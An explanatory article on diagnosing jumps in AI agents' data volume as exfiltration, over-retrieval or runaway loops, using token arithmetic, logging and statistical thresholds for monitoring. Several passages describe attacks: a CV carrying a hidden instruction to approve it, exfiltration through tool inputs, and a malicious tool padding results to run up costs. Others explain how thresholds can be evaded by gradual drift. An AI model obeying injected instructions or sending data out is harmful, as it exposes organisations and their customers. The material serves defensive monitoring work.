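# Why an AI agent sends far more data than usual: telling exfiltration, over-retrieval and runaway loops apart

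## How an agent moves data and what can make the volume jump

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model reads a request, calls software tools such as a search function, a database query or an email program, reads what they return and decides on the next step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and search internal documents, so an agent often has access to both confidential data and a way to send it out. Operators can monitor how much data an agent sends. When the amount jumps to many times the usual, the agent may be passing data to someone who should not have it (exfiltration), fetching far more than its task needs (over-retrieval), or repeating itself without making progress (a runaway loop).

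### One session, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows, and other agents work in much the same way. The program around the model first assembles a text, called the context, from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer, which ends the run, or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given inputs. If it is a tool call, the program runs the function, appends the result to the context and sends the whole context to the model again. A session is one such run, from the user's request until the model gives a final answer or the run otherwise stops.

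Providers measure this text in tokens, the numbered vocabulary units that software converts it into before the model processes it, while network equipment counts bytes. A token of ordinary English is roughly four characters, or about four bytes, but the ratio varies. Program code and random strings such as passwords need more tokens for the same number of characters, and the format of agents' requests adds more bytes.

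Suppose a customer-service agent has to find out why a customer paid twice in March and email her an explanation. The first model call carries 3,000 tokens. The model queries the billing database, which returns 2,000 tokens of payment records, so the second call carries 5,000. The model then searches the company's billing rules, which returns 2,500 tokens, so the third call carries 7,500. The model writes a 200-token email and calls the email tool to send it. The fourth call carries about 7,700 tokens, and the model replies with a closing message. The tools returned 4,500 tokens and the customer received 200, but the host (the machine on which the agent's program runs) sent the model about 23,200. Because each call resends the earlier context, the total in longer sessions grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

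The host does not have to send everything each time. OpenAI's service lets a program refer to an earlier response that the provider has stored and send only what is new. Codex does not use this option, Bolin explains, partly to support customers who do not allow OpenAI to store their data, and this privacy safeguard increases the traffic. Where the provider does hold the history, the network carries far fewer bytes, but the token count barely changes because earlier tool results can still enter later billable inputs, as Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Billable State*. Codex also replaces a context that has grown too long with a shorter version, a step it calls compaction, so the size of successive calls climbs and then drops. Caching, in which the provider reuses its computation for the unchanged part of the context, lowers Codex's bill but does not change its traffic.

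Many agents search documents by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software first splits an organisation's documents into passages and indexes them, usually by turning each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the agent submits a query, the search software returns the k passages most similar to it. The developer typically sets k. The program places these top-k passages in the model's context, and the model then writes its answer. The volume depends more on k and the length of the passages than on the question. At 500 tokens a passage, five passages make up the 2,500 tokens of the billing example, and fifty make up 25,000, most of which may be irrelevant to the request.

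### Three flows in one figure

A single figure for "data sent" can combine three flows. Model traffic goes from the agent's host to the model and is mostly context that has been sent before. Retrieved volume is what tools, search indexes and databases return to the agent. The host then sends the same text to the model with every later call, so adding retrieved volume to model traffic counts that text several times. Outbound volume is what the agent sends through tools, such as emails, uploads and web requests, to destinations other than its model.

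Each flow is best measured in a different place. A model gateway, a server through which an organisation routes its calls to models, can count model traffic. The tool log covers retrieval, and the network log records how many bytes went to each address. The contents of these records depend on how developers set them up. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a widely used open standard for monitoring software, recommend that the record of a model call include the number of input, output and cached tokens and the server's address. For a tool call, they recommend recording the tool's name and an identifier. Recording the tool's inputs and results is optional and off by default, and the conventions have no field for their size. A tool log that uses the defaults can therefore show that an agent called the email tool forty times, but not whether the emails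 contained greetings or customer files.

As a workaround for retrieved volume, Zhang and colleagues approximate the size of a tool's result by the increase in input tokens from one model call to the next. In the billing example, the second call was 2,000 tokens longer than the first, which matches the payment records. The estimate also includes whatever the model wrote in between, and it fails when compaction shortens the context.

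The size of the model's context doesn't show how much data an agent sends out. An email tool, for example, can attach a file straight from disk, so the model writes only the file's name and the contents never enter the context. The network log will show the size of that transfer, though encryption usually hides what was in it. If the tool runs on another company's server, the network log won't show what that server passes on either.

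### The three causes

Exfiltration is the deliberate movement of data to a recipient or place not authorised to have it, whether the intent is an attacker's, an insider's or the agent's. Published definitions differ on whether intent is required. The definition from the US standards institute NIST, reproduced in OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), covers any "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". IBM's *What is data exfiltration?* requires the transfer to be intentional and covert. BigID's *AI Agent Data Exfiltration*, a page from a data-security software vendor, explicitly includes agent error and misconfiguration, on the grounds that the damage can be the same.

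BigID is right about the damage, but the narrower sense of exfiltration works better for diagnosis. Under the broad sense, an agent that carelessly sends restricted records to an outside model has exfiltrated them, so the term no longer distinguishes theft from a badly written query as the cause of the jump. IBM's requirement of secrecy is less useful because it can exclude attacks that are visible in the log. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes sensitive data placed in the inputs of a tool that can send or write, such as one that sends email or updates a customer record. The transfer then looks like a normal action to anyone who reads the log.

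Over-retrieval is fetching more data than the task needs, including through RAG. It differs from what BigID calls excessive access, which is a permission broader than the task requires, as when a support agent can query every customer account although it needs only its assigned cases. An agent may hold such a permission for years without using it, whereas over-retrieval always moves data. Over-retrieval is hard to identify because somebody has to judge from the request what the task needed, which no standard log field records.

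A runaway loop is a series of repeated model or tool calls that makes no progress and that no effective limit stops. Repetition alone is weak evidence of one, because every agent loops. A coding agent that runs a test forty times may be fixing forty faults. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to a path through the program that can keep triggering costly actions with no effective bound on that path, even if the program has a limit somewhere else. The paper's analysis works on source code and leaves out loops whose lack of progress shows only in the meaning of the calls. An operator has to consider those loops too, because an agent can rephrase a failed search fifty times without making the same call twice.

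Three variations on the billing session show that different causes can produce similar total volumes. In the over-retrieval version, the database query lacks a filter and returns 60,000 tokens instead of 2,000. In the loop version, the agent repeats the payment query, receiving the same 2,000 tokens each time, until an operator stops it at the thirteenth model call. In the exfiltration version, the email goes to an outsider with a 690-kilobyte customer file attached from disk. The volumes below assume four bytes per token.

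| Session | Model calls | Retrieved volume | Model traffic | Outbound volume | Total sent by the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 18 KB | 93 KB | 1 KB | 94 KB |
| Over-retrieval | 4 | 250 KB | 789 KB | 1 KB | 790 KB |
| Runaway loop | 13 | 96 KB | 780 KB | 0 KB | 780 KB |
| Exfiltration | 4 | 18 KB | 93 KB | 691 KB | 784 KB |

Each of the abnormal sessions sends about eight times the normal amount, but you can tell them apart by comparing the separate columns. Real cases can be harder to distinguish. A stolen password is only a few tokens long, so sending it would not noticeably change any of these figures, and a loop that includes the email tool would also raise outbound volume.

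### Where the model runs

Over-retrieval increases model traffic, which leaves the organisation only if the model is outside it. *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* (Vaughan, 2026) lists three addresses to which Codex can send its requests. Two belong to OpenAI, and the third is the user's own machine, for models that run locally. If the billing agent used an outside provider, the 789 kilobytes of the over-retrieval session would leave the company's network, and a monitor at the network's edge would record a large transfer to another firm. With a local model, only the email would leave. The agent's behaviour is the same in both cases, including the missing filter in its query.

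A monitor at the network border can therefore miss over-retrieval entirely when the model runs in-house, and can mistake it for a leak when the model runs elsewhere. The model server's address shows which case applies. The provider name in the log is less reliable. OpenTelemetry warns that it may differ from the actual provider, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models.

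A transfer to a known address can still be unacceptable. A contract may let the provider process customers' names and payments but not their health records, and an unfiltered query can return all three. BigID suggests asking what data leaves, which service receives it and whether the provider keeps or reuses it. A transfer within the company can also be unacceptable, for example when a personnel file reaches the wrong department.

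### How the causes overlap

Two causes can occur in one session, and one may be used to bring about another. The link is often prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, one of its technical directors, describes recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may comply. This requires no access to the system beyond submitting a document for it to read.

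Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection because database software can keep commands separate from the data they act on. A language model receives both as a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between them. David C therefore compares it to a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that someone without them can steer, and doubts that developers will ever fully remove the weakness that allows prompt injection. In the worst case, an attacker can use every tool the agent has.

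An attacker can use an agent to retrieve a large amount of data. MITRE's *Data from AI Services* describes adversaries who collect sensitive information through an organisation's own AI systems, including from sources that users cannot reach directly. Zenity, a security company that worked with MITRE on its agent entries, notes that a RAG database can contain most of an organisation's internal documents. Until the data is sent out, such a session looks like over-retrieval and works by the same mechanism.

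Attackers can also cause loops. In the attack that Zhang and colleagues study, a malicious remote tool returns a plausible result padded with filler and asks for another check. The agent keeps checking, and because each result stays in its context, it processes that result again at every later call. The attacker wants to run up the victim's bill and neither needs nor takes private data, so an investigator who equates attacks with theft would search for an outbound transfer and find nothing. The tool doesn't have to be malicious. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can supply only ordinary inputs, such as documents, web addresses or support tickets, and these may be enough to keep an agent running if it lacks a limit.

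Secrets also leak by accident. If the unfiltered billing query returns a column of passwords along with the payments, an agent that uses an outside model sends the passwords to that model's provider. Nobody intended the disclosure, so it is not exfiltration in the sense above, but the company may still have to change the passwords.

Mechanism, intent and harm are therefore separate questions that call for different evidence. Call counts, token counts and destinations can largely establish the mechanism. Intent depends largely on where an instruction came from, and harm on what the data contained and who received it. Judging either usually requires the text itself. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software should not record that text by default because it is sensitive and often large. David C advises organisations to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including all model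 inputs and outputs. These recommendations conflict, and OpenTelemetry's caution is reasonable, since BigID counts logs among the places from which sensitive data can leak. As a compromise for production systems, OpenTelemetry suggests storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and keeping only a reference to it in the log. An organisation that kept no content before the jump can often still work out how the volume arose, but will have little evidence of who intended it.

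## Theory: how repeated context multiplies the data sent

Each model call resends the earlier context, so the volume the host sends depends on the number of calls as well as the amount of data fetched.

### Adding up the calls

Let P be the number of tokens in the opening text that makes up the first model call. Let T be the number of tokens in each tool result and N the number of model calls in the session. The first call carries P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the last P + (N − 1)T. Their sum is the formula that Zhang and colleagues give for cumulative input:

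N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

The first term is the opening text, which the agent sends N times. The second term covers the tool results. The agent sends the first result with all N − 1 later calls, the second with N − 2, and the last with only one, for a total of N(N − 1)/2. On average, it sends each retrieved token N/2 times.

The first term grows in proportion to N and the second roughly with its square, so tool results make up most of the total in a long enough session. The two terms are equal when N = 1 + 2P/T, which is the sixth call if the opening text is 5,000 tokens and each result is 2,000. In a much longer session, doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the total, while doubling the size of the results at most doubles it.

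The formula assumes that all tool results are the same size and that only tool results lengthen the context. If sizes vary, a large document adds most when the agent fetches it early, because the first result counts N − 1 times and the last counts once. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a paper on the token cost of models that reason at length, points out that the model's own output also lengthens the context if the program keeps it. If the program keeps all G tokens the model writes per call, T in the formula becomes T + G. Reasoning that the provider hides does not necessarily lengthen later inputs, but it can still take up bandwidth. In Bolin's description of Codex, the program receives the model's reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with the next request.

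A benchmark in InfoQ's *Stateful Continuation for AI Agents* allows a rough check of the formula against real traffic. The benchmark ran three coding tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with simulated tool results, and recorded the bytes the host uploaded. In a typical task of ten calls, requests grew from 2 KB on the first call to 38 KB on the last, which implies about 4 KB of new material per call. The formula then gives 200 KB for the task, compared with a measured average of 176 KB. Because the tasks varied in length, the formula can only approximate that average.

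### Three sessions with the same total

The following sessions use invented numbers. In the normal session, an agent makes 10 model calls. Each call sends the opening text of 5,000 tokens and all earlier tool results, which are 2,000 tokens each. The session therefore sends 50,000 + 45 × 2,000 = 140,000 tokens, or about 0.56 MB at four bytes a token.

If the agent gets stuck and makes 40 calls, with everything else unchanged, it sends 200,000 + 780 × 2,000 = 1,760,000 tokens, or about 7.04 MB. If it makes the usual 10 calls but each tool result is 38,000 tokens long, it sends 50,000 + 45 × 38,000 tokens, which is also 1,760,000. If the agent runs a normal session but also uploads a 6.48 MB file by reference, straight from disk, the host again sends 7.04 MB, although the token count is still about 140,000.

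| Session | Model calls | Tokens per tool result | Outbound share of bytes sent | Growth over the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway loop | 40 | 2,000 | 0% | Each call is 8 KB larger than the one before, for 40 calls |
| Over-retrieval | 10 | 38,000 | 0% | Each call is 152 KB larger than the one before, for 10 calls |
| Exfiltration | 10 | 2,000 | 92% | Each call is 8 KB larger than the one before, with a single upload of 6.48 MB |

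All three send about 12.6 times the normal volume. Making four times as many calls increases the volume as much as making the results nineteen times as long, so a loop can produce a surprisingly large total from small, ordinary-looking steps.

The sessions also become abnormal at different points. The over-retrieval session stands out at its second call, which carries 43,000 tokens instead of 7,000. The loop is identical to the normal session for its first ten calls, so a monitor that compares call sizes by position can't detect it until the eleventh, when the normal session has already ended.

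Zhang and colleagues measure how far an attack inflates a session by dividing the total by the size of the first call, a ratio they call the cost amplification factor. It is 28 for the normal session and 352 for both the loop and the over-retrieval session, so it doesn't help to separate those two. It also depends heavily on P, so for the same tool results, an agent with short instructions gets a higher factor than one with long instructions.

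An agent that reads forty different 2,000-token files, one per call, and needs them all produces almost the same numbers as the loop. Over-retrieval can also appear as a single large step rather than ten equal ones. If the first tool call returns 182,000 tokens and the later ones return the usual 2,000, the session total is again 1,760,000 tokens, but the calls jump in size once and then grow at the normal rate.

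### History held by the provider

The formula applies to bytes on the network only if the host resends the history. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* confirms that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, resends it with each request. Codex did too when Bolin described it in January 2026. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) reports that by April, Codex had moved most of its traffic to a connection that stays open for many calls and carries only new text from the host. xAI's *WebSocket Mode* describes the same arrangement, and Google's *Interactions API* also lets a program refer to stored history by an identifier.

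Each piece of text then crosses the network once, so the host sends only P + (N − 1)T tokens' worth of bytes to the model. In InfoQ's benchmark this cut the upload from 176 KB to 32 KB per task. For the illustrative sessions, the effect is to pull apart totals that were equal before:

| Session | Sent by the host, history resent | Sent by the host, history held by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.56 MB | 0.09 MB |
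| Runaway loop | 7.04 MB | 0.33 MB |
| Over-retrieval | 7.04 MB | 1.39 MB |
| Exfiltration | 7.04 MB | 6.57 MB |

The upload is now 71 times the normal volume, while the loop has shrunk to less than four times. When its agents switch to provider-held history, an organisation that monitors only network bytes will therefore find bulk uploads easier to notice and loops harder. The token count still shows the full size of the loop, and OpenAI bills the stored history as input.

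Provider-held history can also cause a jump in the amount of data sent. OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* explains that if the program has turned off storage and the server no longer has the earlier response in memory, the request fails and the program must resend the full context to continue. InfoQ notes that these connections close after an hour, so a longer session has to reconnect at least once. If the loop session lost its connection just before the last call, a host that had been sending 8 KB at a time would send 332 KB. This data would go to the model's usual address and repeat text the host had already sent, though a network monitor might classify it as an upload.

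### Caching and the bill

Caching leaves the traffic unchanged, but it saves a lot of computation. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model on a laptop's graphics chip with a 65,536-token context. The model took 48.1 seconds to process a request from scratch and 0.21 seconds when the repeated part was cached.

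Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million ordinary input tokens, $5 per million tokens written to the cache and $0.20 per million tokens read back from it. Without caching, the loop and the over-retrieval session would each cost $7.04 in input. If caching worked at every step, the loop would cost about $0.75 and the over-retrieval session about $2.02. The loop would cost less because it is mostly repeats, with only 83,000 tokens of distinct text compared with 347,000 in the over-retrieval session. The normal session would cost $0.14.

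A spending alert can therefore distinguish two sessions with the same token count, but it can also go off when the agent has done nothing new. Anthropic's cache entries expire after five minutes without use by default, so a slow tool can bring back the full price. Changing models mid-session in Claude Code has the same effect on the next request. Anthropic warns that if a company routes its agents through a gateway that strips out the markers that control caching, the company pays the uncached rate for the entire conversation history on every turn. For the normal session, this would raise the input cost from $0.14 to $0.56 with no change in the data sent.

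Cached tokens can also distort the token count. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes, for example, a search tool that runs on the provider's servers and makes several model calls internally. The usage record for one request shows 63,000 ordinary input tokens, 270,000 tokens read from the cache and 1,400 output tokens. Anthropic's client software adds these up to 334,400, although the real context may be only 63,000 tokens long. An operator who reads the sum as the context size would then overestimate it about fivefold.

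### Shortened context

Every model has a context limit. The last call of the over-retrieval session would carry 347,000 tokens, which is more than some models can take. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, has a limit of 128,000 tokens for input and output together. With that model, the session would fail at the fifth call unless the program removed some of the context first.

If the program caps the context at W tokens, the total sent over N calls grows in proportion to N instead of N². *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares the two approaches for a conversation that adds 500 tokens per turn. Resending everything takes roughly 6 times as many input tokens as a fixed 4,000-token context after 100 turns, and 13 times as many after 200.

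Which measurement changes depends on where the history is shortened. Anthropic's context editing removes old tool results on the provider's side, before the model reads the request, so the host still sends the complete history. By default, it starts when a request exceeds 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results. In the over-retrieval session, the model would read at most about 119,000 tokens per call and 962,000 in total, a little over half the original total. The loop's token counts would not change, because its largest call is 83,000 tokens. The host would still send 7.04 MB in each session, so two sessions with equal byte counts would have very different token counts.

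Compaction can reduce both figures if the program replaces earlier messages with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also describes a version in which the provider creates the summary once the input passes a set length, then ignores everything before the summary. The program keeps appending to its history. In Claude Code, producing the summary takes an extra request containing the entire conversation, so there is one more large call just before traffic drops.

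Summarising also removes the accidental safeguard of a full context window. A loop that adds 2,000 tokens per call would fill GPT-4o's context after about 62 calls and stop with an error. If the agent summarises its history whenever it runs out of room, the loop can continue indefinitely unless the operator has set a separate limit.

Developers cannot always delete old results to reduce the data sent, because the agent may still need them. Zhang and colleagues ran the same 12 tasks with two providers under three policies: keeping all earlier tool results, dropping them, or replacing them with short factual summaries. On tasks whose results repeated the relevant facts, keeping everything cost 21 to 36 per cent more than the alternatives, after cache discounts. On tasks that required a separate fact from each step, agents whose results had been dropped completed only 2 of 12 with either provider,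 while agents given summaries completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. The policy is a normal design choice that measurably affects volume, so a baseline recorded under one policy does not apply to another.

### Sub-agents and tool inputs

Some agents divide their work among sub-agents, each with its own context. In the illustration, forty calls in one session send 1,760,000 tokens, but four sub-agents making ten calls each send 4 × 140,000 = 560,000. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a system in which each sub-agent gets a short task description, makes a single model call and returns its answer. The coordinating model receives a compact record of completed actions instead of the full history. This largely removes the quadratic term, although the coordinator's record still grows.

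The number of calls alone therefore poorly predicts how much data such a system will send. An operator also needs to know which context each call belongs to, and a network log may not show this. OpenAI's persistent connection can carry up to 16 model responses at once, from separate conversations or branches of one conversation. A sudden rise in traffic on that connection could come from one runaway agent or a dozen sub-agents working normally.

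Data that the model writes into a tool's input, such as the text of an email, is also sent again with later calls. The program adds both the input and the result of a tool call to the context, as Bolin shows for Codex. If the model pastes 20,000 tokens of customer records into an email at the fifth of ten calls, the email carries 80 KB out of the organisation. The same records then go to the model with each of the five remaining calls, which adds 400 KB of model traffic, so the leak looks mostly like a larger context. Clearing old tool results may not stop the records from being resent, because Anthropic's context editing leaves tool inputs in place by default.

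Pasting is also slow. GPT-4o can write at most 16,384 tokens in one reply, or about 65 KB of ordinary text, so it would need 99 replies to paste the 6.48 MB file that the agent in the illustration uploaded with one short command. A large leak through tool inputs therefore tends to raise the number of calls, the model's output and the outbound volume together, while an upload by reference can raise the outbound volume with almost no change in the other two.

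## Theory: what a volume threshold can and cannot detect

The calculations so far compared abnormal sessions with a single normal session of 0.56 MB. Normal sessions vary, so an operator needs a baseline (the distribution of a measurement over normal sessions of the same kind) and a threshold above which a session counts as unusual. Together they determine how many normal sessions trigger alerts and how much data can leave without triggering one.

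### Building a baseline

A baseline is most useful when it pools only similar sessions. AWS's guidance, *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, recommends a separate baseline for each agent, because thresholds that suit a document-search agent produce false alarms or missed detections on a coding agent. One agent's tasks can also differ widely. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran agents on simulated customer-service tasks. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, telecom tasks used an average of 277,000 tokens and retail tasks 93,000. If an operator pooled the two, an average retail session could triple its token use and still look like an ordinary telecom session. Chen and colleagues fit a separate baseline for each combination of model and task domain.

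Dividing sessions into narrower groups requires more data in total. A common rule, explained below, requires at least 99 normal sessions per group for a false positive rate of 1 per cent. An agent with four task types and two models would need eight baselines, and therefore at least 792 sessions. A busy agent can produce these in a day, but the collection period should also cover the regular cycles of the work. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) puts the usual period at days, or sometimes weeks. It gives the example of a maintenance job that transfers large files once a month. If the job does not run during the collection period, it will probably trigger an alert the next time it runs.

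Because a new agent has no history, its developer can estimate a baseline by running a hundred or more realistic test tasks before launch, though real users may ask for things that the tests left out. The developer can also borrow a baseline from similar agents. Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies* describes a comparable method for employees, which compares each person with colleagues who have similar job titles or use similar document sites. For agents, the obvious peers are those with the same model, tools and type of task. The formula for cumulative input also gives a provisional limit. If the developer expects at most 30 model calls, with 5,000 tokens of opening text and 2,000 per tool result, a session should send no more than 4.08 MB.

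A baseline can become unreliable when the agent changes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, average token use with Qwen3.8-Flash was 56 per cent higher than with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on telecom tasks, but 16 per cent lower on airline tasks. An operator who switches models therefore can't correct the old baseline by a single factor. Prompt changes also affect volume: 1,000 extra tokens of instructions add 40 KB to a session of ten calls. A US Defense Department rule, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2024), requires administrators to rebuild baselines periodically. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a study of thresholds for phishing filters, recommends a strict order after any update to the filter: finalise the new version, collect fresh data known to be normal, set the threshold, then deploy. The same order suits an agent whose model or instructions have changed.

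### Four ways to set the threshold

Suppose an agent has the opening text and tool results just described, but the number of model calls varies from 6 to 30. A session of N calls then sends 4N(N + 4) KB. The operator records 99 normal sessions:

| Model calls | Volume per session | Number of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 240 KB | 15 |
| 8 | 384 KB | 25 |
| 10 | 560 KB | 25 |
| 12 | 768 KB | 16 |
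| 15 | 1,140 KB | 10 |
| 20 | 1,920 KB | 5 |
| 25 | 2,900 KB | 2 |
| 30 | 4,080 KB | 1 |

Most sessions send less than 0.8 MB, while a few send several times as much. Agent traffic tends to be skewed this way because of the quadratic growth described earlier.

The simplest threshold is a fixed limit, here a round 1 MB. A second method adds a multiple k of the standard deviation to the mean. With k = 3, a mean of 0.71 MB and a standard deviation of 0.61 MB, the threshold is 2.5 MB. A third method uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sessions from their median. Statisticians usually multiply the MAD by 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation on bell-shaped data. With a median of 560 KB and a MAD of 176 KB, adding three scaled MADs to the median gives a threshold of 1.3 MB. The fourth method uses a high percentile of the baseline,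 in this case the largest of the 99 sessions.

The last column of the table below shows each threshold after replacing one of the shortest baseline sessions with the 7.04 MB runaway loop from the previous section.

| Rule | Threshold | Normal sessions above it | Threshold with one loop in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 1.0 MB | 18 of 99 | 1.0 MB |
| Mean plus 3 standard deviations | 2.5 MB | 3 of 99 | 3.4 MB |
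| Median plus 3 scaled MADs | 1.3 MB | 8 of 99 | 1.3 MB |
| High percentile | 4.1 MB | 0 of 99 | 7.0 MB |

On bell-shaped data, about one value in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean. Here it is one in 33, so an operator relying on the textbook figure would get more than twenty times the expected number of false alerts. Taking logarithms of the volumes before applying the rule reduces the skew and moves the threshold to about 3.7 MB, which only one session exceeds. The MAD performs worse on the original data because it reflects the spread of the middle half of the sessions and ignores the long upper tail. Raising k would reduce false alerts under either rule, but adjusting it until the rate looks right amounts to choosing a percentile by hand.

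The percentile has the opposite weakness, because one undetected loop in the baseline raises it to 7.0 MB, and an identical loop would then pass. A larger baseline protects against this. With 999 sessions and a 1 per cent false positive rate, the threshold is the 990th smallest value, so nine abnormal sessions at the top cannot push it above the largest normal session.

Operators can also clean the baseline. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), a statistics paper, analyses baselines that mix normal and abnormal cases and proposes approximately removing the abnormal ones before setting the threshold. Deleting sessions merely because they are large would be a mistake. If the operator removed the three largest normal sessions from the example, the threshold would drop from 4.1 to 1.9 MB, and about 3 per cent of normal sessions would exceed it. It is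 safer to remove only sessions that someone has investigated and found abnormal.

AWS recommends thresholds that adjust automatically to recent traffic. It expects them to produce fewer false positives than static ones, though its guidance gives no figures. Automatic adjustment keeps the baseline current, but Scarfone and Mell point out that an attacker who increases malicious activity slowly enough can get the system to treat it as normal. A fixed limit alongside the adaptive one would at least cap how far the baseline can drift.

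### The order-statistic rule

The percentile method has an exact form. Sort the n baseline sessions by volume and let α be the false positive rate the operator will accept. The threshold is the session at position

ℓ = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Statisticians call the value at a given position in a sorted sample an order statistic.

The rule works because a new normal session, if it comes from the same process as the n baseline sessions, is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined sorted list. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top n + 1 − ℓ places, which has a probability of at most α. With 99 sessions and α = 1 per cent, ℓ is 99, so the threshold is the largest session and a new one has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding it. With 98 sessions, ℓ is still 99, but there is no 99th session, so the rule can't provide a threshold.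 A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 sessions.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents the same rule as a p-value. The monitor counts the baseline sessions at least as large as the new one, adds one, and divides by n + 1. It flags the session if the result is α or less. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so the method is well suited to skewed traffic.

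The 1 per cent is an average over all the baselines the operator might have collected. An unlucky sample of 99 sessions may contain no large ones, which makes the threshold too low. Ignoring ties, a threshold set from 99 sessions has a 14 per cent chance of flagging more than 2 per cent of future normal sessions. An operator needs at least 299 sessions to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than 1 per cent. Minimum sample sizes of this kind predate language models, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes, and come from Neyman-Pearson classification, a branch of statistics.

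The rule works poorly on measurements that take only a few values. When Bista and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate emails for phishing, it used just ten different scores. A threshold set for 1 per cent false positives had to be placed above a large group of tied scores, and in testing it flagged only 0.1 per cent of legitimate emails and 56 per cent of malicious ones. A looser threshold caught 89 per cent of the malicious emails but exceeded the 1 per cent target. Counts of retries or destinations per session can cause the same problem, but byte and token counts rarely do.

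The guarantee also depends on future normal sessions resembling past ones. Bista and colleagues show that if the distribution of normal cases shifts by ε, the false positive rate can rise to as much as α + ε. Here ε is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to any event. If a new feature turns one normal session in twenty into a much longer kind, the bound rises from 1 to 6 per cent. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that data collected over time often violate the assumption because neighbouring observations depend on each other. A database outage could make hundreds of agents retry their queries within the same hour, producing a month's worth of false alerts at once. Chen and colleagues use the same formula for ℓ in a more elaborate procedure for setting token budgets, but state that their version provides no such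 guarantee.

### Why most alerts are false

A threshold with a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alerts if exfiltration is rare. Suppose an organisation runs 20,000 agent sessions a day, of which 2 are real exfiltrations. The threshold flags 1 per cent of normal sessions and catches half the exfiltrations. Each day it produces about 200 false alerts and, on average, one real one. If an analyst spends five minutes on each alert, reviewing them takes almost 17 hours a day.

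Security researchers have known this problem for decades as the base-rate fallacy. In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alert is real:

P(intrusion | alert) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I)]

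where I is an intrusion and A an alert. Even if the detector caught every intrusion and flagged only one normal record in 100,000, a third of its alerts would be false. At one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real. Axelsson judged that most operators would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time, based on studies of industrial plants, since nobody had tested the question in computer security.

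In the agent example, catching both exfiltrations instead of one would raise the share of alerts that are real exfiltrations to only 1 in 100. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 1 in 21, but only if the higher threshold still caught half the exfiltrations, which is unlikely.

Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alerts that are false to a chosen level α. It sorts the p-values of m sessions from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the p-value is no more than kα/m, and flags every session up to that position. This again requires a large baseline. With n normal sessions in the baseline, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). To flag a single session out of 20,000 with α = 10 per cent, the procedure needs a p-value of 0.000005 or less, so the baseline must contain at least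 199,999 normal sessions.

Adding a second condition is more practical. Suppose the monitor also checks whether the agent sent data to an address it had never used before. If 2 per cent of normal sessions and 90 per cent of exfiltrations do this, independently of volume, requiring both conditions leaves 4 false alerts and 0.9 real ones a day, so nearly 1 alert in 5 is real. Each independent condition multiplies the odds of exfiltration by the share of exfiltrations that meet it, divided by the share of normal sessions that do. Exceeding the volume threshold multiplies the odds by 50, and sending data to a new address multiplies them by 45.

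However, the two conditions may not be independent, because long sessions have more opportunities to contact new addresses. If 20 per cent of normal sessions above the volume threshold contact a new address, 40 false alerts remain and only 1 alert in 45 is real. Before relying on a second condition, an operator should therefore measure how often it occurs among normal sessions that the first has flagged. Microsoft's product for monitoring employees has a related check for sequences of steps, such as downloading files and then emailing them outside the organisation. Combining conditions also misses any theft that doesn't meet both, including any sent to a familiar address.

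Another option is to wait for more evidence before acting on an alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for this. If a transfer is under way, however, more data can leave during the wait.

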